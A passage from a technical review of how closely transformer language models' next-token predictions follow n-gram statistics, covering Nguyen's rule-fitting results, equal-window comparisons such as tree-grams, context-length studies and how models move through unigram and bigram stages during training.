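| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories, best rule of the full set | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
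| TinyStories, backoff | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Wikipedia, best rule of the full set | 24.3% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia, backoff | 24.3% | 42.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% |

On Wikipedia, backoff barely improves after the third token, and its distance from the transformer grows slightly, from 0.597 with four tokens to 0.600 with seven. This is probably because long matches are rare. If a seven-token phrase occurs once in the corpus, backoff assigns all the probability to the one word that followed it, while the transformer usually spreads its probability over several words.

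The numbers in the paper's abstract are slightly higher because the rule was chosen with a different distance, called L∞, which is the largest difference in probability for any single token. With this distance, the best rule's first choice matched the transformer's 78.9% of the time on TinyStories and 67.7% on Wikipedia, rounded to 79% and 68% in the abstract. In both versions, Nguyen chose the rule by its distance and only then checked whether the first choices agreed, so neither version gives the highest agreement that the 610 rules could reach.

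Nguyen notes that L∞ distance can be small even when two predictions are very different. If one prediction gives 100 words a probability of 0.01 each and another does the same for 100 different words, their L∞ distance is only 0.01, but their variational distance is 1. The rules selected using L∞ can also be strange. In Nguyen's Wikipedia examples, the optimal rule for the word after "Keith tells" uses neither word. It goes back seven tokens to "because" and counts what came two places after "because" elsewhere in Wikipedia.

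Even at 78% agreement, mismatches add up quickly over a sentence. If every token had an independent 78% chance of a match, the best rules would match all of a 20-token sentence with probability 0.78^20, or about 0.7%, and the average sentence would have 4.4 mismatches. At Wikipedia's 65%, the chance of a complete match would be about 1 in 5,500. For half of all 20-token sentences to match completely, agreement would have to be 96.6%.

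Mismatches come in clusters, so treating them as independent is a simplification. In the story about Roxy, the rules match the transformer's first choice 17 times in a row, from "Once upon a time" to the end of "there lived a rhinoceros". If mismatches were independent, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Complete matches are therefore probably more common in formulaic passages than the calculation suggests, and less common elsewhere.

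### Model size makes little difference

If large models used counts less than small ones do, the rules should fit them worse. Nguyen trained models of three sizes for one pass through each corpus:

| Parameters | TinyStories: model's accuracy | TinyStories: agreement with best rule | Wikipedia: model's accuracy | Wikipedia: agreement with best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 63.2% | 77.9% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
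| 420 million | 65.9% | 77.9% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.9% | 78.2% | 54.9% | 65.0% |

Accuracy rises with model size, while agreement with the best rule rises slightly if at all. The difference of 0.3 percentage points on TinyStories is about what one would expect from sampling error with 22,000 tokens. The variational distance to the best rule is almost unchanged on TinyStories and falls a little on Wikipedia, from 0.397 to 0.388, but the L∞ distance rises slightly on both. The larger models are further from the simplest rules. When the rules use only one token of context, the distance on Wikipedia rises from 0.737 to 0.768.

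A single fixed predictor gives a clearer trend. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with a 5-gram model that uses Stupid Backoff. The rank correlation between the two falls from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Pythia comparison covers a wider range of model sizes, and its 5-gram counts come from Wikipedia instead of the models' own training data. Choosing the best of the 610 rules for each prediction may also hide the trend, because when a larger model stops following one rule, another may happen to fit and keep the agreement at the same level. The stable 78% is therefore weak evidence that larger models depend on counts as much as smaller ones.

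### Predictions that stay the same when training is repeated

Nguyen found that for longer contexts, how well the rules fit depends more on whether the transformer makes the same prediction when retrained than on how often the context occurs. This is unexpected, since training pushes predictions for frequent contexts hardest towards the counts.

He trained the 160-million-parameter model five times on the same stories, in a different order each time. For each context, he measured the variational distance between the predictions of every pair of models. He calls the average of these distances the model variance, which is near 0 when all five models agree. He then sampled about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training corpus, some that occur only once and others that occur hundreds of thousands of times. For each one, he chose from eight suffix rules the single rule that came closest to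 the five models on average.

He repeated the comparison for other kinds of context. This table gives the R² of a straight-line fit for each:

| Contexts | How often the context occurs, against distance from the rule that keeps all of it | Model variance, against distance from the optimal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single tokens, TinyStories | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| First token of a story, with the marker that opens it | 0.58 | 0.84 |
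| Seven tokens, TinyStories | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Six tokens, Wikipedia | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The two columns use different rules, and part of the gap between them arises because the right column has more rules to choose from. For seven-token contexts, Nguyen also compared model variance with the distance from the rule that keeps the whole context, and the R² was 0.52, compared with 0.35 for frequency. For single tokens, frequency has a slightly higher R² than model variance.

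The interesting cases are rare contexts on which all five models agree. A sequence of seven tokens may occur only once in the corpus but end in a phrase that occurs thousands of times. In such cases, the rule that keeps all seven tokens often fits badly, while a rule that keeps only a shorter suffix fits well. Nguyen takes this as a sign that transformers do something like backoff.

Part of the relationship is a mathematical necessity. If a rule is within 0.1 of two predictions, those predictions can't be more than 0.2 apart. The average distance from a shared rule must therefore be at least half the model variance, so no single rule can closely fit predictions that change a lot from run to run. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because five models could agree on a prediction that is far from every rule. That rarely happens, which is an empirical finding. It would be harder to get by luck than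 the 78%, because one rule has to fit all five models and is chosen from eight candidates instead of 610.

A simpler reading, though, is that some next words are so predictable that any competent model and almost any sensible rule give them nearly all the probability. Low model variance and a good fit would then both follow from easy predictions. Nguyen doesn't report a comparison that holds predictability fixed.

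Later work makes this reading more plausible. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models of the same size trained from different random seeds. The models were most alike on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and least alike on rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. They were also very similar where the actual next token was easy to predict. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test n-gram rules, but one would expect short patterns to predict function words well.

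The experiment also gives the transformer the seven tokens alone, whereas in training such a sequence almost always came after a long text. To measure the effect of this difference, Nguyen trained a second transformer that could use only one token of context. Its predictions were much closer to the bigram counts than those of the normal transformer given the same single token. Some of the normal transformer's distance from the counts therefore comes from training with longer contexts, not from an inability to store bigram statistics.

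### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen separates the form of a prediction from its selection. Form is the kind of calculation that produces the prediction, here a ratio of counts for some pattern. Selection is the choice of a pattern for a particular context. His results are about form: a fitting pattern often exists, but the only way to find it is to run the transformer and compare its prediction with each pattern's.

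Someone with the corpus and all 610 rules but no transformer could not reproduce the 78%, because picking the best rule for each prediction requires the transformer's output. Backoff, the only procedure in the paper that works without that output, reaches 56.7%. The gap, about 21 percentage points on both TinyStories and Wikipedia, shows how much selection contributes but not why. Part of it may reflect a regular way in which transformers decide which tokens matter, and the rest comes from having many guesses for each prediction.

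Even in the toy corpus, the pattern "tired" would fit perfectly if the transformer nonsensically predicted "cat" with certainty after "the tired dog". A close fit is therefore weak evidence of why the transformer made a prediction.

In an appendix, Nguyen addresses the concern that he has too many rules. He grants that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each giving its word a probability of 1, would always reach 100% agreement, but says those rules would be far from most predictions. For example, when a transformer divides its probability evenly between two words, a rule that gives one of them a probability of 1 is at a distance of 0.5. The average distance for his full set falls from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven, which he takes as evidence that the larger sets approximate the transformer better.

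This is only a partial answer. Each larger set contains all the rules of the smaller ones, so the distance to the closest rule would have fallen or stayed the same even if the extra rules had been random. The size of the drop matters, and the paper has no baseline for it. One could apply the same 610 patterns to a context from an unrelated story and measure how close the best of them comes to the transformer's prediction. If the distance were still near 0.3, the fit would be mostly luck, while a much larger distance would support Nguyen.

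The agreement figures give his view some support. Going from 8 suffix rules to 128 keep-or-drop rules multiplies the number of rules by 16 and raises agreement on TinyStories by 5.5 percentage points. Adding wildcards multiplies the number of rules by less than 5 but raises agreement by 6.9 points. If only the number of guesses mattered, the larger increase in rules should have helped more. This evidence is weak because dropping tokens often creates a sequence that never occurs in the corpus, and a rule that does so makes no prediction.

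Some of the optimal rules also resemble the crude kind. Nguyen lists the rule for each token of the Roxy story and how often its pattern occurs in the corpus. Nine of the 56 rules use patterns that occur only once or twice. To predict "to" after "Roxy loved", the optimal rule uses the second half of the name ("oxy"), a wildcard and "loved", a pattern that occurs once in 480 million tokens. "Loved to" occurs more than 500,000 times, so "loved" alone seems a much better reason to expect "to". But a pattern that occurs once gives its continuation a probability of exactly 1, which can be closer to a transformer's high-confidence prediction than a frequency based on many occurrences is. The rule that best matches the transformer's prediction may therefore not be the most believable one.

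Nguyen also replies that he only claims to describe the predictions. This is a fair defence of the paper, and the description is informative. On simple text, a small transformer's top prediction is usually the word that most often followed some pattern of nearby tokens in its training data.

### Replacing the choice with a fixed formula

Later studies have mostly avoided choosing a rule for each token. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* cites Nguyen's result but relates the probability a model gives a word to three quantities fixed in advance: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together, these account for up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that language models give to words in ordinary sentences.

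The 98% is a firmer result than Nguyen's 78% in one respect, because the three quantities don't change from word to word to suit the model. It shows less in other respects, since it is the best result from more than 1,400 saved copies of models, many of them from early in training. It also concerns only the probability of the word that actually came next, and a formula can capture which words are likely or unlikely overall without identifying the model's first choice in a particular context. Similarity of meaning is one of the three quantities, so the result isn't due to n-gram counts alone.

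Another approach is to look inside the network for how it selects a rule. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does this by reading patterns such as "Vancouver … speaks" → "English" from the weights of attention heads. Nguyen has a similar aim, and discussed turning his descriptions into explanations of internal mechanisms in a podcast interview, MLST's *Is ChatGPT an N-gram model on steroids?* (2024). As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a procedure that picks the right rule from his set without first seeing the transformer's prediction.

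Even with such a procedure, rules about individual tokens would probably not be enough. Nguyen thinks the best language models clearly go beyond them, for example when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request. He speculates that models may apply similar rules to categories of words. In the toy corpus, a rule that matches "tired" followed by any animal would predict "slept" after "the tired dog" because the corpus contains "the tired cat slept". A rule that requires the word "dog" could not use that phrase. But categories would also multiply the number of possible rules, so without a way to choose among them in advance, it would be even easier to get a better fit by chance.

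## Long context or better use of short context: comparisons at a fixed window

Most of the comparisons so far gave the transformer more context than the n-gram models could use. The transformer may predict better because it uses more distant tokens, or because it makes better use of the same few tokens. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, noted that people often attributed neural models' advantage over n-gram models to distant context. Testing that explanation requires comparing predictors that use the same number of tokens.

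N-gram counts may predict poorly even from very short contexts, because most possible contexts never appear in the text being counted. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^3, or about 1.3 × 10^14, possible contexts of three tokens. The 83 TB of internet text that Xu and colleagues indexed contains roughly 20 trillion tokens, so it can include at most a sixth of these contexts. The real share is far smaller, because common contexts occur many times each.

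This overstates the problem, since most of the missing contexts are gibberish that nobody will write. In the infini-gram test on the Pile, the four tokens before the one to predict appeared in sequence somewhere in the corpus more than 90% of the time. But finding a context once or twice isn't enough to estimate what follows it. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) report in *What's in a Tree?* that 60% of the 8-grams in their training text, a 529-million-token subset of TinyStories, occur only once.

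### Loss at window n

Let *L*(*n*) be a predictor's average loss when it can use only the previous *n* tokens. Here *n* leaves out the predicted token, so a trigram model has a window of 2. No predictor can bring *L*(*n*) below *H*(*n*), the conditional entropy that Shannon measured for letters, here for a window of *n* tokens. The excess is the average KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the predicted one:

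*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*) + average KL(true, predicted)

The floor *H*(*n*) depends only on the text, while the excess depends on the predictor.

Suppose in ordinary English, "slept" follows "tired dog" 70% of the time and "ate" 30% of the time. A perfect predictor with a two-word window then has an average loss of 0.61 nats after "tired dog". Backoff to "dog" in the toy corpus gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. Better estimation could remove the difference of 0.08 without more context. To get below 0.61, a predictor would need more context, such as an earlier sentence that mentions an empty food bowl.

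A transformer's lead over an n-gram model with a shorter window is therefore the drop in *H* from the short window to the long one plus the difference in excess loss. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) splits the loss in the same way and argues that a longer window lowers *H* but raises the excess loss, so a trained model can get worse when its window grows.

### Estimating the floor with transformers

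We need to know *H*(*n*) to tell how much of a predictor's loss is avoidable. Counting can estimate it only at very short windows, for the same reason that n-gram models work poorly at longer ones. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with trained transformers instead.

They used TinyStories and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tokenized both with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained a separate model from scratch for each of many amounts of training text and recorded its loss at every window length. Most models resembled GPT-2 and had about 98 million parameters.

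Each of these losses is an upper bound on *H*(*n*). As the training text grew, the losses at short windows fell and then levelled off. On TinyStories, they levelled off at about the same values for GPT-2-style transformers, Llama-style transformers and Mamba, a network without attention. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that this shared limit is *H*(*n*). The agreement makes that likely but doesn't prove it, since networks that learn from the same text in similar ways could all miss the same regularity. If they did, *H*(*n*) would be lower than the shared limit, and the losses of n-gram models would be even further above *H*(*n*) than the comparisons below suggest.

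The estimated entropy falls roughly as a power law:

*H*(*n*) − *H*(∞) ∝ *n*^(−γ)

*H*(∞) is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the power law to the loss itself, which amounts to setting *H*(∞) to zero, and got an exponent γ of 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Each doubling of the window then lowers the floor by about 20% on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText. The TinyStories fit covers windows from 1 to 16 tokens, over which the floor falls by about 60%. The WikiText exponent is much less certain, because only the first three points of the curve had clearly settled.

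So context is worth a lot even in simple children's stories, provided that a predictor can make use of it.

### How much text a longer window needs

A model can learn to use the token *n* places back only if its training text contains a detectable relationship between tokens that far apart. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this relationship by comparing, for each distance, how often every pair of tokens occurs that far apart with how often it would occur if the two tokens were independent. They then took the largest singular value of the matrix of these differences, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern. This value falls as *n*^(−β), with β at 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for WikiText.

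A training text of *D* tokens also contains chance coincidences, whose size shrinks as 1/√*D*. The real pattern stands out from them only if *n*^(−β) is larger than some multiple of 1/√*D*. This gives a longest usable window of

*n*\*(*D*) ∝ *D*^(1/(2β))

On TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable window about 3.7 times as long. Suppose that a model also learns quickly to make good use of everything inside that window. Its loss is then close to *H*(*n*\*), and combining the two power laws gives

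*L*(*D*) − *H*(∞) ∝ *D*^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent γ/(2β) is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues compared it with how fast the loss fell as they added training text. Using the first five to eight points of each learning curve, they got 95% intervals that lie between 0.173 and 0.195 for TinyStories and between 0.132 and 0.169 for WikiText. With 12 points, the TinyStories interval drops to 0.149–0.175. The theory allows for some slowdown of this kind, because the usable window can't grow past the models' longest window.

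The theory also applies to each window separately. Doubling the window should multiply the text needed to reach the same stage of learning by 2^(2β), or about 3.4, and lower the loss at that stage by about 20%. The loss curves for different windows should therefore have the same shape and differ only in scale. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them accordingly, the curves nearly coincided on both datasets. The match was visibly worse for values of β outside its margin of error. One exception is the Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves line up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

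For windows of up to 12 tokens, a GPT-2-style model's losses approached their floors faster than the overall loss fell. These transformers are therefore limited mostly by how far back they can reach, and less by how well they use nearby tokens.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect the reverse for n-gram models, because a table of counts can't apply what it records about one context to another. Going from a window of 8 tokens to one of 9 multiplies the number of possible contexts by 8,192. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only about six next tokens are realistic at each step (an uncertainty of 1.8 nats), the table would need about six times as much text to cover each realistic context as well as before. By the scaling law, a transformer needs only (9/8)^(2β) times as much, an increase of 23%.

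On the same assumptions, 10,000 times as much text would add about five tokens to a count table's window and make a transformer's usable window almost 190 times as long. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, where the usable window never exceeded a few tens of tokens.

Counts of token pairs can predict how fast transformers improve, even though counts of longer sequences predict text poorly, because pair counts don't become sparse as the two tokens get farther apart. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens has only about 67 million possible pairs at any distance.

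### Tree-grams and other predictors with equal windows

Das and colleagues put the expectation about n-gram models to the test. On TinyStories, with the same kind of tokenizer, they compared more than a dozen predictors at equal windows of up to 31 tokens. (They include the predicted token in *n*, so their longest *n* is 32.)

They introduce the tree-gram, a neural network with a strictly limited window. It turns each token into a vector and combines neighbouring vectors in pairs by multiplying their corresponding entries, with further processing after each merge. Every layer roughly halves the number of vectors, so 32 positions shrink to 17, then 9, 5, 3 and 2. A second pass carries the combined information back down to the last position, where the network predicts the next token.

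Das and colleagues call this an n-gram model because it predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. But it learns by gradual adjustment, as a transformer does, instead of storing counts, and what it learns about "tired cat" can affect its prediction after "tired dog". Its success shows what a predictor without attention can achieve in a short window by sharing information across similar contexts, but it isn't evidence that counts are enough.

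| Predictor | What happens as the window grows |
| --- | --- |
| Raw and smoothed counts (up to 7 tokens) | Match tree-grams at the shortest windows, then fall behind |
| Longest-match lookup, mixed with single-token frequencies | Improves up to 3 tokens, then gets worse and levels off |
| Longest-match lookup, mixed with a neural model | Improves, then levels off by about 7 tokens |
| Simple neural network with a fixed window | Improves up to 15 tokens, gets worse at 31 |
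| Tree-gram | Improves up to 31 tokens, but matches the estimated entropy only up to about 7 |
| Deep transformers and Mamba | Reach the estimated entropy throughout |

The lookup is the ∞-gram model with a cap on the length of the match. Das and colleagues mixed it with other predictors, which can keep a missing continuation from making the loss infinite. They attribute its decline to the rarity of long exact matches. Matches that occur only once also make the lookup overconfident, which can raise the loss sharply. Cagnetta and colleagues had listed infini-gram among the models that agree on the limiting entropy, which is compatible with this result only if the models agree only at very short windows.

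The lookup stops improving early, which gives a rough idea of how far its loss could fall with better estimation. A predictor that does no better with 15 tokens than with three can't have a loss below *H*(3). By the power law for TinyStories, *H*(15) is 59% of *H*(3), so the lookup's loss with 15 tokens must be at least 1.7 times the estimated floor, *H*(15). A shorter window can't explain any of the excess, because both figures are for 15 tokens.

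Models that share information across contexts don't always beat the tree-gram. The simple neural network, which feeds the whole window into a few layers, had a higher loss than the tree-gram at every window size. Das and colleagues also tried three models built from networks of small tensors. The best of them had a loss 0.19 nats higher than the tree-gram's with two tokens of context. With 31 tokens, the gap was 0.95 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity 2.6 times as high.

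At windows longer than about seven tokens, the tree-gram's loss increasingly exceeds the estimated entropy. This is partly because the transformers used for that estimate were trained on about six times as many tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. For a fairer comparison, Das and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 12 layers with the same window, about the same number of parameters and the same number of training steps as the tree-gram. The tree-gram did better than the shallow transformers at windows of up to about seven tokens, but worse than the deep ones at longer windows.

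So how a network combines the tokens matters even when the window is the same. Attention might be the reason, since it can pick out a relevant word at any position in the window, while the tree-gram always merges the same positions. The evidence for this is thin, because the shallow transformers were also wider than the deep ones, to keep the number of parameters equal, and Das and colleagues say they may not have found the best way to train tree-grams.

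Few of the losses are given as numbers, but those that are show why comparisons need equal windows. The main tree-gram, with a 31-token window, had a validation loss of 1.847 nats, and a version that merges different positions reached 1.805. A 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer from the earlier study, with a 128-token window, reached 1.242. From these figures alone, a reader could attribute the whole difference to long context, but the transformer also had more training and combined tokens differently.

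English grammar probably doesn't explain why the trees work. When Das and colleagues had the network learn which neighbours to merge, it concentrated on a few arrangements, but two training runs shared none of their 100 most probable arrangements.

### How far back the useful context goes

The tree-gram experiments stop at 31 tokens. Other researchers have studied much longer windows by removing or altering part of a trained model's context and measuring what changes.

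Khandelwal and colleagues measured how limiting context affects the perplexity of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Its perplexity was within about 1% of the full-context value with the last 150 tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles or 250 of Wikipedia articles. More than 200 tokens of context helped it predict rare words, but it needed only about 10 for words such as "the".

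They also shuffled parts of the context. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch did little harm unless it affected the most recent 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing those words with random text increased the loss. The LSTM was therefore sensitive to which words occurred that far back, but not to their order.

A longest-match lookup can't use this kind of context. If "vet" and "leash" appeared a paragraph ago, "dog" becomes more likely, but the lookup can use that only if the corpus contains the whole paragraph word for word. The LSTM never trained on shuffled or shortened contexts, so these tests may exaggerate how much it needs the missing information.

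*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the smallest number of preceding tokens a language model needs to predict the actual next token with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were tested on stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases.

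Vakilian and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why n-gram methods do as well as they do. But their search started at 32 tokens, so it can't show whether five tokens would have been enough. Although 32 tokens is a short context for a transformer, it is very long for a table of counts. The typical longest match in the Pile was only six tokens.

The 75–80% also leaves out every token that the model didn't predict correctly and confidently in the first place, and these are likely to be the harder ones. In a second test, Vakilian and colleagues asked how often the shortened context gives nearly the same probabilities for all tokens as the full context does. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

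| Text | Tokens kept | Enough for the correct first choice | Enough for a similar distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government reports | 96 | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | 64 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78.2% | 31.7% |

On Wikipedia, more than two thirds of the model's next-token distributions change noticeably when the context is longer than 64 tokens. The distant context often changes the probabilities of the alternatives without changing the top prediction, which affects loss but not accuracy.

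The average loss keeps falling well beyond 96 tokens of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss per character of four language models depends on context length. On web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Shannon stopped at 100 letters and thought the uncertainty was levelling off there. The loss also fell slowly on Wikipedia, and on poetry it seemed to stop falling altogether.

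Half of this decline comes from a growing group of tokens that become almost certain as the context gets longer, and the other half from small improvements across the remaining tokens. This is compatible with the findings of Vakilian and colleagues. Most of a model's first choices depend on nearby text, but there are always some tokens, such as a name from the opening paragraph, that can be determined only from much earlier text.

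A long context may also help by making it clearer what kind of document the text comes from. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if this were the only benefit, the remaining uncertainty for a known kind of document would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character. They also counted pairs of characters directly in the web text and found statistical dependence between characters thousands of positions apart, so the long-range structure isn't an artefact of the models.

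Their loss figures are only upper bounds on the entropy of each text. Cagnetta and colleagues add that we can't expect the losses to converge to that entropy, because the models were trained on different corpora from those used in the test.

### How the gap divides

On TinyStories, with windows of up to 15 tokens, the effects of longer context and better use of context can't be separated cleanly, because each depends on the other. With only one or two tokens of context, counts predict about as well as any network, so better estimation can add little. Extending the window from 3 tokens to 15 lowers the minimum achievable prediction error by about 41%, but count lookup doesn't benefit because most contexts of that length are too rare to give reliable counts. A network that shares information across similar contexts can achieve this reduction. The tree-gram achieves the full reduction available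 up to about seven tokens, a 24% drop, and deep transformers achieve it up to 15.

Dividing the 41% between longer context and information sharing would be arbitrary, because either one alone achieves almost nothing. N-gram counts already predict worse than neural models at context lengths well short of a sentence, so the common view that neural models win through long-range context is misleading. At longer ranges, a transformer already shares information well, and its gain from more context depends on how much useful information the distant text contains.

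By the rough estimate above, a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times the size of the TinyStories sample, would extend the useful window of n-gram counts from about three tokens to about eight. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary web text, which is less predictable than children's stories. Sentences in the newspaper articles that Khandelwal and colleagues used average about 21 tokens, so even an eight-token window would cover less than half of an average sentence.

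## How closely models follow n-gram statistics as training proceeds

The comparisons so far used finished models. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, show that predictions resemble n-gram statistics most closely early in training. Predictions first resemble overall word frequencies, then bigram statistics, then the statistics of longer n-grams, and they later move away from the shorter ones.

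### Word frequencies come first

A network with random weights gives every token about the same probability. The easiest improvement is to make common tokens more likely in every context. In the toy corpus from the first section, a model that gives each of the six words a probability of 1/6 has a loss of 1.79 nats. Predicting the overall frequencies instead (4/13 for "the", 3/13 for "slept" and so on) lowers the loss to 1.67, the lowest a model can reach without using the context.

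This first step makes some predictions worse. "Tired" appears once among the 13 tokens, so its probability drops from 1/6 to 1/13 everywhere, even after "the", where it comes next a quarter of the time.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) saw the same thing in real networks. They trained an LSTM, a GPT-2-style transformer, and two models that fill in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. They measured the probability each model gave to particular words at about 200 points in training. Many of these probabilities moved towards the word's overall frequency, even for words like "lollipop", which are so rare that random guessing would have given them a higher probability.

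They also tracked the KL divergence between the unigram distribution and each model's predictions. In all four models it fell and then rose. Any improving model will move towards word frequencies to some degree, because they are useful for predicting text. But that alone doesn't explain why the models moved away again while their predictions kept improving.

This stage is visible in the text that models generate. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on web text. After 100 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the generated passages contained the phrase "of the first". After 10,000 steps, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is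 a great way to make a difference in your life." The sampling method favoured likely tokens, which exaggerates the repetition, but the order of these changes is still clear.

### Bigrams and longer sequences

Chang and Bergen repeated their measurement with bigram statistics. The predictions moved toward the bigram distribution early in training, partly because a model that has learned only word frequencies is already closer to it than a random model is. (The unigram and bigram distributions were 3.86 bits apart on average.) But after the predictions started to move away from the unigram distribution, they kept getting closer to the bigram distribution for a while before moving away from that too. A transformer's design doesn't favour the adjacent token at the start of training, because the numbers that encode position are still random, so the bigram stage must come from training.

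Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to 5-grams. At 222 checkpoints in each run, they recorded the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token) for each of a million tokens of new text. The correlation between the model's surprisal and unigram surprisal peaked at around step 1,000. The peaks for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams followed in that order.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test. They generated text from n-gram models of the Pile and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. In text from a bigram model, each token depends only on the one before it, so the best possible predictor is the table of bigram counts, which has a loss of 2.04 bits per byte. A model that uses grammar or topic to predict such text will have a higher loss.

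Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. One would expect the rise if the model had begun to rely on longer contexts. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, or adapting to patterns in the prompt. Early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had the same loss at every position in the generated text, while later checkpoints had lower loss at later positions. The later model seems to learn from the text itself that only the last token matters, though the evidence for this is correlational. In smaller models, the loss eventually rose again, perhaps because they have less capacity to retain the early statistics alongside what they learn later.

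On 3-gram and 4-gram text there was no such rise, although the 3-gram loss levelled off for a time.

Nguyen also measured the average distance between the predictions of his 160-million-parameter TinyStories model and the closest rule throughout training. For rules with up to four tokens of context, the distance fell at first and later rose, but for rules with up to six or seven tokens, it was still falling when training ended. The seven-token set contains all the shorter rules, so the continued fall must come from rules that reach back further than four tokens.

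The closest rule also predicted the actual story better as training went on, even where its distance from the model had stopped shrinking. This is some evidence that the model was moving towards more useful statistics and not just rarer patterns, which are easier to match by chance. It doesn't remove the problem that the rule is chosen after seeing the model's prediction.

### Separately trained models agree most on word frequencies

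Fehlauer and colleagues give a timetable for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, based on the KL divergence between copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. The table combines their results, those of Belrose and colleagues, and the timing of the correlation peaks in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

| Training steps, out of 143,000 | What happens in Pythia models |
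| --- | --- |
| 0 to 16 | Predictions stay close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Predictions approach word frequencies, and the copies become more alike |
| 64 to 256 | Loss on text generated from unigram and bigram counts is at its first low point |
| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions leave word frequencies, and the copies become less alike |
| About 1,000 | Correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities peaks |
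| After 2,000 | The copies of larger models slowly become more alike again |

All of the sharp changes come in the first 1.4% of training.

The table puts the closest match to bigrams at two different times, probably in part because the tests use different text. Around step 1,000, a model is probably starting to use two or three tokens of context. Its predictions on natural text still correlate well with bigram probabilities, but in text generated from bigrams the extra tokens are noise, and using them raises the loss.

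Later in training, models seem to follow 3-gram and 5-gram counts less closely than they had followed word frequencies. All the copies train on the same corpus, so matching its longer n-gram counts that closely should have kept them alike. Instead, they moved apart just as they began to use context, although each copy's loss kept falling. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the copies were further apart at the end than before training began.

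Chang and colleagues, however, found correlations above 0.95 between the surprisals of different runs at every checkpoint after step 1,000. Their runs were also most alike when their predictions matched word frequencies, but the correlation fell only slightly afterward. As Fehlauer and colleagues point out, the surprisals of two models that predict from word frequency alone have a correlation near 1 even if one model gives common words much more probability than the other, while KL divergence reflects the difference. Every correlation between a language model and an n-gram model in this section can miss differences of this kind.

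### A test for overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough to overfit. During training, he also measured its loss with only the last one to seven tokens as context.

With two or more tokens, the losses on training stories and new stories stayed close together, and both eventually rose. The model got worse at continuing short fragments even of stories it had already seen several times. Nguyen attributes this to an overfitting network using its capacity to memorize long passages and losing some of what it had learned about short contexts.

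This suggests a way to detect overfitting without setting any text aside. Researchers can cut training passages down to a few tokens, measure the model's loss on them at intervals, and stop training when the loss starts to rise.

This effect differs from the departure from short rules in normal training. A model that isn't overfitting stops following bigram counts when it has read half a story because it has better information, but it can still predict well from just one or two tokens. The overfitting model gets worse at these short-context predictions too. Nguyen's evidence comes from one model on one dataset. Transformers also rarely see such short inputs in training, so part of the rise might reflect growing trouble with unusual inputs rather than lost statistics.

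### The regression behind the 98% figure

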